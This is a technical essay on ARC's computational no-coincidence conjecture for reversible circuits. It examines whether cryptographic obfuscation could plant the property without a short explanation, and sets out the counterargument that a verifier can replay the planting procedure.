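# Can cryptography produce circuits with striking properties that have no short explanation?

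## The conjecture that surprising circuits have short explanations

The computational no-coincidence conjecture in theoretical computer science is, roughly, that any circuit with a property far too improbable to be luck also has some feature that explains the property, and that a computer can check the explanation quickly. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, gives the full statement. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and no proof or refutation is known so far. Cryptography is the natural place to look for a refutation, since cryptographers specialize in hiding structure.

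The conjecture builds on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), Gowers proposed that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He called this the "no-coincidence principle". The reason he has in mind is an argument that makes the fact unsurprising, even if it falls well short of a proof.

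One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which lies within a million millionth of a whole number. Someone who didn't know the theory would rightly suspect that this is more than luck. Number theorists can write the number as a series whose first two terms, 640,320³ and 744, are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are extremely small.

ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. It chose to state it in terms of circuits, partly because many mathematical statements translate into statements about circuits. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, becomes a statement about a family of circuits that do the relevant multiplications and additions.

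### The statement

A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns one string of bits into another. In a reversible circuit, each gate permutes its possible inputs, so no two inputs give the same output. A gate on three bits permutes eight patterns, so there are 8! = 40,320 such gates. Because every gate can be undone, the whole circuit can be too, so it permutes the strings it acts on.

A reversible circuit on 3n bits has property P if it sends no input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n zeros. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it sends every input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n ones. A P-circuit is a reversible circuit with property P.

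The conjecture is that there exists a verifier V, an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. V reads a circuit together with a second string, the advice, and either accepts or rejects. It has to meet two conditions:

- For every P-circuit, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice whatever makes V accept.

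Advice that makes such a verifier accept is a short explanation of the circuit. The advice need not prove that the circuit has P, and the two conditions don't require that anyone be able to find it.

ARC also defines "random", in a footnote. The circuit has n² layers, each with n three-bit gates, so every one of the 3n wires enters exactly one gate per layer. The wires are grouped into threes at random, and each gate is chosen uniformly at random from the 40,320 possible gates. For n = 16, the circuit has 48 wires, 256 layers and 4,096 gates. ARC suspects that the details matter little as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well.

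ARC tried two simpler properties before settling on P. The first was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. A trivial verifier could check this by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every answer was 1. Also, under some natural distributions, such as deep layered circuits, most random circuits compute a constant function, so there was nothing surprising to explain. ARC next tried circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output all zeros. Sampling doesn't help there, because an ordinary circuit outputs all zeros on only about one input in 2ⁿ, but the problem with random circuits remained. ARC then chose reversible circuits because they can't compute a constant function. Sampling doesn't help with P either, since someone who tries inputs ending in n zeros needs about 2ⁿ attempts to expose an ordinary circuit that lacks the property.

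### What ARC wants from it

ARC's practical interest is in neural networks. A trained network does far better on its training data than a random network of the same shape, so it resembles a circuit with an improbable property. ARC hopes to explain this performance completely in terms of the network's internal mechanisms. People might not understand these explanations, but ARC wants to use them in algorithms, such as ones that flag outputs the network reached in an unusual way or estimate how often a network will do something rare and harmful.

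ARC's programme assumes that such explanations exist, because ARC believes that surprising mathematical structure always has an explanation. ARC found that other researchers were divided over this belief and that arguing about it in the abstract led nowhere, so it wrote a formal version. ARC says that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and lead it to a new research direction, unless the refutation only exposed a mistake in the wording.

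### How improbable the property is

Suppose that a random reversible circuit behaves like a random permutation of the strings of 3n bits. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. Each of them has an output that ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If these events are roughly independent, the probability that none of them happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

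The approximation holds because (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) is close to 1/e, and raising to the power 2²ⁿ is the same as raising to the power 2ⁿ twice. A typical circuit has about 2ⁿ inputs that violate P, and a P-circuit has to avoid all of them.

When n = 1, the circuit is a single random gate on three bits. Four inputs end in a zero, and P requires all four to go to the four outputs that end in a one. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 4! × 4! = 576 do this, which is one in 70. The formula gives one in 16 because it treats the four events as independent, and with only eight strings they are far from independent. One in 70 is also more than 1%, so the 99% clause fails at n = 1, and the conjecture has to be read as a claim about larger n. The formula's error quickly stops mattering as n grows.

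Estimates of this kind are common in mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), an earlier ARC paper, describes the default behind them, which is to multiply the probabilities of two events when there is no information on how they are related. A very similar calculation in the paper concerns SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. It gives a probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, that some 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. Such an estimate is open to revision if somebody notices a connection between the events, and in the circuit that flips every bit the connection is easy to see.

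The following calculation from ARC's distribution, which is not a published result, compares the strength of the coincidence with the number of circuits that might display it. To specify one layer, one chooses a grouping of the wires into threes and then a gate for each group. At n = 16 that takes 362.1 bits, so the 256 layers take about 92,700 bits. An event of probability 2⁻ᵏ corresponds to k bits. P at n = 16 has probability e^(−65,536), which corresponds to about 94,500 bits, slightly more than it takes to specify a circuit.

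| n | Layers | Bits that specify a circuit | Bits of luck that P costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 225 | 75,800 | 47,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 92,700 | 94,500 |
| 17 | 289 | 112,000 | 189,100 |
| 20 | 400 | 186,100 | 1,512,800 |

At n = 15 there are so many circuits that about 2 to the power 28,500 P-circuits should exist by chance. At n = 16 the expected number is about 2 to the power −1,800. As n increases further, the improbability of P, measured in bits, doubles at each step, while the length of a circuit's description grows only a little faster than n³. The expected total over all n from 16 upwards is therefore far below one.

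Still, P-circuits of this shape exist for every n. For example, a circuit is a P-circuit if its first layer flips every bit and its remaining layers consist of gates that do nothing. From n = 16 on, even one P-circuit is more than we would expect by chance. In this sense every P-circuit in ARC's family is surprising, and Gowers's principle then suggests that each has a reason.

Small n is not a problem for the conjecture, because a verifier can try all the relevant inputs, a fixed number that is about a billion at n = 15. Very large circuits are not a problem either. P-circuits are likely to arise by chance only when the circuit's description reaches about 1.44 × 2ⁿ bits, and a verifier allowed time polynomial in that length can run the circuit on all 2²ⁿ inputs. The remaining possibility is a circuit of moderate size that, against these odds, has P for no reason. ARC does not expect anyone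 to be able to prove that no such circuit exists, so it thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics.

### Why 99% and not 100%

A property is in NP if, whenever it holds, there is a short certificate of this that a computer can check quickly. It is in coNP if there is such a certificate whenever it fails to hold. Finding a certificate may be much harder than checking it. Gowers compares this to looking for a lost phone, which you recognise at once but may spend an hour trying to find.

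P is in coNP, because a single input can prove that a circuit lacks P. The input must end in n zeros and produce an output that does too, which anyone can check by running the circuit once. No comparable way to certify that a circuit has P is known, and the obvious method goes through all 2²ⁿ inputs. ARC shows, by a reduction from a standard problem, that P is also as hard as anything in coNP. If every circuit with P had a short certificate, every property in coNP would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. Hardly any complexity theorists believe that NP = coNP, and ARC's researchers do not.

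If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be false as literally stated, because a few random circuits do have P and V must accept them. The sensible reading is that no advice makes V accept any circuit that lacks P. This version is equivalent to NP = coNP. If such a V existed, it would check certificates for P, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then P has certificates, and the program that checks them serves as V.

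The 99% version is much weaker. V may accept circuits that lack P, provided that such circuits are rare among random ones. For example, it could accept every circuit with unusual proportions of gate types, because almost no random circuit has them. In a subtler example from ARC, a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the remaining 2n with no discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so about 1/e of such circuits, or 37%, have P. V must accept that 37% and seems to have no way of telling them from the others. The natural solution is to accept the whole family because n bits never change. Those unchanged bits explain how a circuit could come to have P, although they don't prove that it does.

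All the difficulty therefore lies with circuits that have P and otherwise look like random ones.

### Three tools from cryptography

Cryptographers make things that have a definite structure and look as if they had none. They do it with a few basic tools.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes. Gowers invites his readers to find the two prime factors of 35,873,023. They are 5,347 and 6,709, which takes a minute to check by hand but much longer to discover. With primes of several hundred digits, no known method for ordinary computers finishes in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the most famous question in the field by showing that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution.

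A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random. A card game on a phone similarly shuffles the deck from a short starting number, but a cryptographic generator must also withstand people who try hard to find a pattern. Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to use a generator to build functions that look random. Luby and Rackoff (1988), in *How to Construct Pseudorandom Permutations from Pseudorandom Functions*, used such functions to build permutations that look random and that the holder of a secret key can run in both directions. Block ciphers, which encrypt most of the world's data, are designed to be such permutations.

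An obfuscator is a randomised algorithm that rewrites a circuit to hide how it works without changing the function it computes. A firm might want one to protect a trade secret in a program it sells. Ideally, customers could run the program and learn nothing about the secret beyond what the program's outputs reveal, but cryptographers have had to settle for weaker guarantees.

### Whether random circuits behave like random permutations

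The estimate e^(−2ⁿ) depends on treating a deep random reversible circuit as a random permutation. Gowers conjectured in the 1990s that no efficient test can tell the two apart. Researchers have proved a weaker, statistical version, that such circuits are approximately k-wise independent. This means that for any k different inputs, the k outputs together have very nearly the distribution that a truly random permutation would give them. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves this for random three-bit gates on neighbouring wires. Two-bit gates would not suffice, because they generate only affine maps, which are easy to recognise. With m wires in a line, about m × k² layers are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and the error is only 2^(−mk). On a square grid the depth falls to about √m × k³. If the gates may act on any wires, roughly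 m × k × log(1/ε) of them bring the error down to ε, by a theorem in *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024).

These theorems protect against a test that sees k pairs of inputs and outputs. An efficient test may look at any polynomial number of pairs, and no family of polynomial-size circuits is k-wise independent for a k that grows faster than every polynomial, so the statistical results alone cannot prove Gowers's conjecture. In 2004, Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that if a permutation is a composition of many simple local steps, four-wise independence is enough to defeat every efficient test. Gay and colleagues cited this conjecture as a motive for their work in 2025. Later that year, *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) refuted it with a counterexample that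 works for any constant order of independence.

Their refutation does not disprove Gowers's conjecture, which is about uniformly random gates, but it weakens the case for it. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, call the conjecture still wide open and say a proof is a distant prospect because it would establish that one-way functions exist. Conversely, He and O'Donnell (2024) showed in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* that if one-way functions exist, reversible circuits of a fixed polynomial size can compute permutations that pass every efficient test. Those circuits are carefully designed, however, and the belief that random circuits do the same rests mainly on the fact that nobody has found an efficient test they fail.

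Even a proof of Gowers's conjecture would not establish the figure e^(−2ⁿ). An efficient test checks only polynomially many inputs, whereas P concerns 2²ⁿ of them, so a circuit with P could pass every such test. But the 99% clause requires only that fewer than 1% of random circuits have P, which a standard pairwise independence argument is enough to prove.

A circuit has P when no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The number of inputs that break this rule has average 2ⁿ and variance at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that there are none is at most the variance divided by the square of the average, which is about 2⁻ⁿ. On 3n bits with k = 2, the error in the theorem for wires in a line is 2^(−6n), which is negligible even when added up over all 2⁴ⁿ pairs of inputs. So at a depth proportional to n, at most about one such circuit in 2ⁿ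 has P, which is under 1% from n = 7. ARC's random wiring is a different layout, but its n² layers go far deeper than this theorem requires.

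## The case that cryptography defeats the conjecture

Almost no random circuit has P, so the conjecture would hold if every P-circuit had some feature that random circuits lack and that advice could point to. Sceptics doubt that every P-circuit does, because cryptographers are good at hiding structure. With a 128-bit key, the block cipher AES can compute at most 2¹²⁸ of the (2¹²⁸)! permutations of 128-bit blocks, yet nobody without the key knows an efficient way to tell it from a random permutation. P-circuits are similarly rare among circuits, and a sceptic expects that somebody could build P into a circuit and hide it just as well.

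It is hard to say how many experts think the conjecture is false. Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher who took his doctorate in Columbia's theory group, wrote that many theoretical computer scientists think so, but he based this only on conversations with a few professors. De Bona, a computer scientist who left an assistant professorship for independent research, wrote in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) that he was "inclined to think the conjecture is false", but gave no argument from cryptography. A researcher who tried to disprove the conjecture, in the working notes *refuting NCP*, thought that the principle should hold for many "squishy" systems for dull reasons but not in general. None of the three produced a counterexample.

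The candidate below is the most natural one. Its parts come from published work, but no published source puts them together in this way.

### A circuit that has P only if a test never fires

The argument starts from ARC's proof that P is hard to certify. Let D be any circuit that takes 2n bits and outputs one bit, and say that D fires when it outputs 1. We can use D to build a reversible circuit on 3n bits, the wrapper, whose input is 2n bits x followed by n bits y. If D fires on x, the wrapper changes nothing. Otherwise, it flips every bit of y and leaves x unchanged. The wrapper is reversible because D reads only x, which never changes, so running the wrapper twice restores the input.

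P is about the inputs where y consists of zeros. If D fires on x, such an input goes to itself, so the output ends in n zeros and P fails. If D does not fire, the output ends in n ones. The wrapper therefore has P exactly when D never fires. (ARC's footnote states this the wrong way round, with P holding when D fires on some input.)

For example, let n = 13, and let D read two 13-bit numbers and fire if both are greater than 1 and their product is 5,347. Since 5,347 is prime, D never fires and the 39-wire wrapper has P. If the required product is instead 35,873,023, D fires on the factors 5,347 and 6,709 in either order. The wrapper then violates P on two of the 67 million relevant inputs, whereas a random circuit of the same width would violate it on about 8,000.

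D can be any circuit. Deciding whether a given circuit ever fires is circuit satisfiability, the standard hard problem in NP, and every other problem in NP translates into it. If every P-circuit had a short certificate, every circuit that never fires would have one too, and so would every property in coNP.

One technical complication is that a reversible circuit normally needs scratch wires that start at zero to compute D, while P quantifies over inputs in which those wires may hold anything. *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing* (Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert an ordinary circuit into a reversible one of proportional size that adds the ordinary circuit's answer to chosen wires if the scratch wires hold zeros, and otherwise does nothing. The wrapper uses this conversion to add D's answer to every bit of y, then flips all of y unconditionally.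 It leaves its input unchanged only if D outputs 1 and the scratch wires hold zeros, so the scratch wires become part of the test's input.

The next step is to choose D so that the reason it never fires is a cryptographic fact. The prime number in the example would be a poor choice, because primes have short certificates. A better D might fire when its input is a seed that makes a particular pseudorandom generator output a particular long string, since the maker can pick a string that almost certainly has no seed.

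### Hiding the wrapper

Even if nobody can certify that D never fires, the verifier V can still accept the wrapper by checking its layout. The advice can specify which wires carry x, which gates compute D, which flip y and which clean up the scratch wires, and V checks that the circuit matches this description. V will also accept wrappers that lack P, which the conjecture allows because wrappers are so rare among random circuits.

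Obfuscating D before wrapping it therefore doesn't help. It makes D unreadable, but the gates around D still copy its answer onto y, and V works without any explanation of D, so the maker has to obfuscate the whole circuit.

The usual standard for this is indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator meets it if, for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated circuit came from. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) explains that this hides a secret in one circuit whenever another circuit of that size computes the same function without containing the secret. The second circuit's obfuscation would have to reveal anything the first's did.

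This is still not enough, because even a perfect obfuscator preserves the function, and V can recognize the bare wrapper from its function alone. Every wrapper whose D never fires outputs x followed by the bitwise complement of y. V can run the circuit on 3n zeros and accept if the output is 2n zeros followed by n ones. This test needs no advice, and a random circuit passes it with probability only about 2⁻³ⁿ, or one in 280 trillion for n = 16.

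The maker can repair this by also scrambling the function with a secret-key permutation that shuffles the strings ending in n zeros among themselves and all other strings among themselves. One could build this permutation in rounds, as Luby and Rackoff built theirs. One kind of round encrypts only x, under a key that depends on y, the last n bits. The other treats y as an element of a finite field with 2ⁿ elements and multiplies it by a nonzero factor that depends on x. The product is zero exactly when y is zero, so neither kind of round moves anything into or out of the set of strings ending in n zeros.

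The maker puts one scrambler before the wrapper and another after it. The first only reorders D's possible inputs, so the combined circuit still has P exactly when D never fires. The second turns strings that end in n ones into strings that look random but never end in n zeros. Someone who could only run the circuit would need about 2ⁿ attempts to notice that such endings are missing. Nobody has proved that these particular rounds look random, but many similar ciphers remain unbroken.

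The maker now has to obfuscate the scramblers and the wrapper together, and the output has to be a reversible circuit, which most obfuscators don't produce. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai published the first obfuscator whose security follows from well-understood assumptions. It belongs to a family whose output works as a compressed store of scrambled programs, each good for a single input. Running the obfuscated program means unpacking the right one and executing it. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides which circuit went in, but its definition does not require hiding that an obfuscator was used. V could accept any circuit with this recognizable format. Converting the output into a reversible circuit would not help the maker, because the conversion leaves its own pattern of scratch wires and clean-up gates.

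The 99% clause applies only to circuits with n² layers of n gates, so V may accept every circuit of any other shape. A sceptic therefore needs an obfuscator whose output has this shape and looks like a random reversible circuit.

### Local mixing

The proposal of Canetti and colleagues comes closest to this. Their circuits consist of gates that read two wires, compute a bit from them and add the bit to a third wire. Running a gate twice undoes it. The obfuscator repeatedly replaces a short stretch of the circuit with a random different one that computes the same thing. Any one replacement is easy to undo, but Canetti and colleagues hope that enough of them will erase the original arrangement. The output has the same number of wires as the input, and its number of gates is proportional to the original number and to a parameter that sets the level of security.

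Their gates are not quite the same as ARC's. Only 46 of ARC's 40,320 gates have this form, so a typical random circuit with n = 16 contains about five of them among its 4,096 gates. V could therefore recognize a circuit made only of these gates by counting them. However, one could restate the conjecture for the simpler gates.

Canetti and colleagues conjecture that local mixing can obfuscate random circuits of bounded length with two security properties. First, two obfuscations of one random circuit should look no more alike than obfuscations of two random circuits that compute the same function. Second, an obfuscation should not reveal which of two equivalent circuits it came from, even to somebody with some information about what each half of one of them computes. They give only informal arguments for the conjecture, but they prove that, under a further assumption, any obfuscator with these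 properties yields an indistinguishability obfuscator for all circuits.

They call this further assumption split-circuit pseudorandomness. The assumption is that, for any circuit C, no efficient test can distinguish between two ways of producing a long circuit that computes the same function. The first is to draw one at random from all circuits of that length that compute C's function. The second is to cut C into a front part and a back part, pick a random circuit R, and join two long random circuits, one that computes the front part followed by R and one that computes the reverse of R followed by the back part. R and its reverse cancel at the join, so the joined circuit also computes C's function. The assumption extends Gowers's conjecture, which concerns only what random circuits compute, to tests that can read the circuit as well as run it.

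This is close to what the sceptic wants. Canetti and colleagues find it plausible that if C is a highly structured circuit, a sufficiently long random circuit that computes the same function looks like an ordinary random circuit in any portion that omits a modest stretch of gates. In the candidate above, the function already looks random, so it is natural to guess that the whole circuit does too. The sceptic doesn't strictly need an efficient obfuscator, because the conjecture covers all circuits, not just those that somebody can make.

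But the assumption is hard to test. Nobody knows how to efficiently sample a random long circuit with a given function, so even if the assumption is false, there may be no efficient way to show it. Canetti and colleagues point this out themselves.

*Circuit complexity and functionality* (2023), an older paper on the same physical picture, compares the mixing to gas spreading between connected containers. In equilibrium, every circuit of a given size and function is equally likely, which would obfuscate all of them. However, the paper argues that local changes that preserve both size and function generically split the space of circuits into disconnected sectors, so a circuit that starts in a special sector would never reach a typical one. Canetti and colleagues' scheme lets the circuit grow, which may or may not connect the sectors.

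The one public test of local mixing went badly. In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, Phantom Zone and 0xPARC offered $10,000 to anyone who could undo an implementation of it. They expanded a random program of 1,024 operations on 64 bits to more than 200,000 operations, and asked for an equivalent program of 1,024 or fewer. In *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty*, Killari (2025) describes how he did it. He built a table of every program with at most three operations on at most four variables. He then repeatedly replaced short stretches of the obfuscated program with their shortest equivalents from the table, and randomly swapped neighbouring operations that did not affect each other. The program shrank to 1,023 operations, and later to fewer than 800, so he had simplified even the organisers' original program.

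The organisers acknowledged that a bug in their obfuscator made the challenge easier, and Canetti and colleagues had argued that a correct implementation would resist attacks of this kind. The break is therefore weak evidence about the method itself. But it does show how a hidden wrapper might be found, since a scheme that works by local replacements may be vulnerable to an attacker who makes local replacements in the other direction.

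Researchers continue to build on the idea. *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits* (Canetti, Luo and Zhang, 2026) shows that if split-circuit pseudorandomness holds, random reversible circuits have a property that yields strong public-key encryption when combined with an indistinguishability obfuscator. Gheorghiu and colleagues adapt local mixing to quantum circuits, and say they offer a framework, not a working obfuscator.

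They also describe a close parallel to the planted P-circuit. A peaked circuit is a quantum circuit that looks complicated but produces one secret string with noticeable probability. Several groups made peaked circuits by starting with a circuit whose secret string was easy to arrange, then applying transformations meant to conceal the string. In most cases other researchers later recovered it efficiently on ordinary computers. The transformations were heuristics without security proofs, as local mixing is today.

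### What a counterexample must achieve

Suppose that the obfuscator works. To see whether the conjecture then fails, it helps to restate it, as De Bona does, in terms of sets of circuits. The circuits that V accepts with some advice form a set in NP, because the advice serves as the certificate. Conversely, any set in NP comes with a verifier. So the conjecture says that some NP set contains every P-circuit and at most 1% of random circuits. The circuits outside that set form a coNP set that contains at least 99% of random circuits and no P-circuit. Hence

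*the conjecture is false exactly when every coNP set that contains at least 99% of random circuits, at all large enough n, also contains a P-circuit for infinitely many n.*

For one direction, suppose the conjecture is false, and take a coNP set that contains 99% of random circuits at all large n. Its complement is an NP set, whose verifier accepts at most 1% of random circuits. If that verifier also accepted every P-circuit from some n onwards, the conjecture would be true. So it fails to accept some P-circuits at infinitely many n, and these lie in the coNP set. For the other direction, if the conjecture is true, the circuits that V never accepts form a coNP set with 99% of random circuits and no P-circuits. The phrase "infinitely many" is necessary because a verifier can handle any finite number of values of n by brute force.

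A coNP set here amounts to a property of ordinary circuits whose absence has a short certificate. For example, ordinary circuits have a normal mix of gate types, and a count of the gates certifies that a circuit doesn't. Ordinary circuits also aren't wrappers in plain view, and a map of the layout certifies that a circuit is one. For every such property, including those nobody has thought of yet, the sceptic needs a P-circuit that has it. Awkwardly for the sceptic, one of these properties is not having been produced by the sceptic's own recipe. The P-circuit may be different for each property. Neyman points out that a refutation could even show that every verifier misses some P-circuit without giving an example.

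Cryptographic security normally means that no efficient test succeeds, which covers only some of the standards. Any set of circuits that an efficient test can recognise is in coNP, but a coNP set may have no efficient test. The verifier receives advice, which can be arbitrarily hard to find.

The working notes *refuting NCP* mention a case where this matters, the planted clique. A clique in a network is a group of points that are all linked to one another. In a random network of a million points, where each pair has an even chance of a link, the largest clique has about 30 members. If somebody secretly links 100 points to one another, no known efficient method can detect the change. But V can detect it if the advice lists the 100 points, since V then only has to check 4,950 pairs. A planted P-circuit has a better chance of fooling V, because P requires something to be absent, and advice cannot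 simply list an absence. But advice can still describe whatever the maker did to bring the absence about.

Indistinguishability obfuscation can't close this gap by itself. Canetti and colleagues note that such obfuscators would exist if P equaled NP. But NP would then also equal coNP, which would make the conjecture true. De Bona observes that disproving the conjecture would therefore also prove that NP differs from coNP, so he expects a disproof to be hard to find.

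Some cryptographic hardness does not help the sceptic. Deciding whether a number has a prime factor below a certain bound seems hard for efficient algorithms, yet a list of the number's prime factors settles the question either way, so the problem lies in both NP and coNP. If D's never firing came down to a question like this, it would have a short certificate. Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan (2016), in *Structure vs. Hardness through the Obfuscation Lens*, asked whether cryptography always implies hard problems of this kind. They proved that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation together do not, at least by black-box reductions. These are the standard method of proof, and they use a cryptographic tool without looking at how it works inside. The result leaves room for cryptographic facts without short certificates, though it does not establish that there are any.

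De Bona's own contribution might make the sceptic's task easier. Take a verifier V that satisfies the conjecture, and call a circuit a mistake if V accepts it even though it lacks P. The mistakes form an NP set, since V's advice together with an input that violates P certifies a mistake. Because P is coNP-hard, an efficient translation turns every mistake into a circuit without P and every other circuit into a P-circuit. A stricter verifier accepts a circuit only if V accepts both the circuit and its translation. It still accepts every P-circuit, and it rejects every mistake whose translation V rejects.

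De Bona assumes that some translation always lets V eliminate at least a fixed fraction of its remaining mistakes. If that fraction were a half, 14 rounds would reduce the error rate from 1% to below one in a million, though the running time rises steeply with each round. Under this assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself, so a sceptic could refute the original by refuting the stronger version. The planted circuits would then only have to get past verifiers that almost never accept a random circuit. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, replied that he did not see why the assumption should be true, and that he found the stronger version plausible anyway.

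## The reply that a planted structure can be explained by how it was planted

If someone builds P into a circuit and hides it, a defender of the conjecture could reply that the advice can reveal how they did it. Suppose the maker uses a procedure M that turns a string r of random choices into a circuit M(r). The string r contains everything the maker keeps secret, such as the scramblers' keys, the target string inside the test D and the obfuscator's coin tosses. In this strategy, called replay, V takes r as advice, runs M on it, and accepts if the result matches the input circuit gate for gate. If V has time to run M, it accepts every circuit that M can make.

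The use of replay to defend the conjecture has not been published, and neither have the proofs below. A reader's comment under the Alignment Research Center's post makes a similar argument. The reader argued that nobody could ever prove a counterexample, because a proof that every circuit in some infinite family has P is finite and could serve as the advice for each of them. That argument does not apply to a refutation of the kind Neyman describes, which gives no example. Replay assumes less than the reader's argument, since V can rerun a procedure without any proof that its products have P.

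### Why replay accepts few random circuits

There are two ways to show that replay satisfies the 99% clause, depending on the maker's procedure.

Suppose first that M provably makes only P-circuits. Then V accepts only P-circuits, and fewer than 1% of random circuits have P. At n = 16, the pairwise independence estimate of that share is about one in 65,536. The defender makes no new assumption, because the conjecture makes no sense unless P is rare. ARC told a commenter who raised the point that it would have to abandon the conjecture if P were common. The length of r doesn't matter in this case.

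Often, though, M makes P-circuits only with overwhelming probability. In the candidate above, D fires when its input is a seed for a particular string, which M picks at random. At n = 16, D reads at most 32 bits, so if the string has 64 bits, at most 2³² of the 2⁶⁴ possible strings have a seed. The chance that M picks a string with a seed is therefore less than one in four billion. An r that leads to such a string gives a circuit without P, but V still accepts it.

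A counting argument covers this case. Each advice string makes V accept at most one circuit, M(r), so V accepts no more circuits than there are advice strings. Suppose a random circuit takes H bits to specify, so that there are 2ᴴ equally likely circuits, and V reads at most H − 8 bits of advice. There are fewer than 2^(H−7) advice strings of that length or shorter, so V accepts fewer than one in 2⁷ (0.78%) of the random circuits.

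At n = 16, H is about 92,700. If the maker derives all the random choices from a 128-bit seed, M can make at most 2¹²⁸ circuits, or about one in 2⁹²⁶⁰⁰ of all circuits of that shape. The argument would still work if the maker used hundreds of times as many random bits. Neyman suspects that the conjecture would still hold if "99%" became "all but an exponentially small fraction", and replay from a short seed easily meets that standard. ARC also thinks the conjecture is probably true even if the advice can be only slightly longer than the circuit, with its length growing almost in proportion to the circuit's size. A seed is much shorter than that.

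So far there is a different V for each procedure M, but the conjecture calls for a single V, and the sceptic may choose M after seeing V. A single V is enough if the advice contains the maker's program as well as the random choices, and V runs that program up to a fixed time limit. Each advice string still leads to at most one circuit, so the same count applies. This universal V accepts every circuit that some program can write out within the time limit, provided that the program and its random choices together are at least 8 bits shorter than a random circuit's description.

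The length of the shortest such program is the circuit's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of how far a string can be compressed. Canetti and colleagues remark that their split-circuit assumption seems similar in spirit to assumptions about how hard it is to tell apart strings of different Kolmogorov complexity. That task is hard for an algorithm that has only the string, but an algorithm that is also given the short program can easily confirm that the string is compressible.

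### Why indistinguishability does not help the sceptic

V's advice may contain the secret used to plant a circuit, which could let V distinguish the circuit from a random one. Cryptographic definitions of looking random don't rule this out, because they only concern an attacker who sees the circuit and not the secret.

The outputs of a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 are easy to recognise with the seed as advice, however secure the generator is. Anyone with the seed can run the generator once and compare, and a random 256-bit string has a seed with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. A planted circuit can likewise be recognised with its key, and cryptographers usually assume that the attacker already knows the rest of the procedure. The procedure and key remain a short explanation even with a better obfuscator or a longer key, unless the key is nearly as long as the circuit's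 description.

Cryptographers sometimes give the attacker advice, but they normally fix it before the maker chooses any secrets, so it is the same for every circuit of a given size. V's advice can depend on the particular circuit.

Replaying the construction of a planted circuit leads to a proper explanation of why the circuit never sends an input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n zeros. Anyone who reads M's program learns that there is a wrapper between two scramblers, and that the circuit has P because D never fires. On its own, the answer "because this program wrote it from this seed" sounds like an evasion. ARC concedes in a footnote that its formal statement does not require the advice to have a natural interpretation as pointing out structure, although it ultimately wants a verifier that relies on structure. It also says that the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying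 reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

### Rewriting steps as a certificate

Neither proof covers a maker who uses more random bits than a circuit's description contains and whose circuits might occasionally lack P. Local mixing can be like this. Each rewriting step involves random choices about where to cut and what to insert, and the maker can take any number of steps. But the steps also contain information that a bare seed does not, because one can see that each step leaves the function unchanged.

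For example, suppose one gate adds wire c to wire a. Four gates can do the same job by adding b to a, c to b, b to a again, and c to b again. After the first three gates, a holds its original value plus c, and the fourth restores b. V can confirm that the four gates are equivalent to the one by trying all eight settings of the three wires.

Longer stretches take a little more work: a stretch of five three-wire gates touches at most 15 wires, so V needs at most 32,768 trials. Canetti and colleagues propose an "inflationary" stage that replaces small groups of gates with slightly larger ones, then a "kneading" stage that replaces somewhat larger groups with others of equal size. The kneading groups grow in proportion to log log n, so the number of trials for each grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. If the gates in a group are not adjacent, V also checks that the gates between them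 can move out of the way without affecting the result.

The advice can therefore consist of the original wrapper with a map of its layout, the scramblers' keys, and the complete list of rewriting steps. V checks the layout, then each step, then that the last circuit on the list is the input. V doesn't have to search for rewriting steps, as Killari did to shorten the bounty program.

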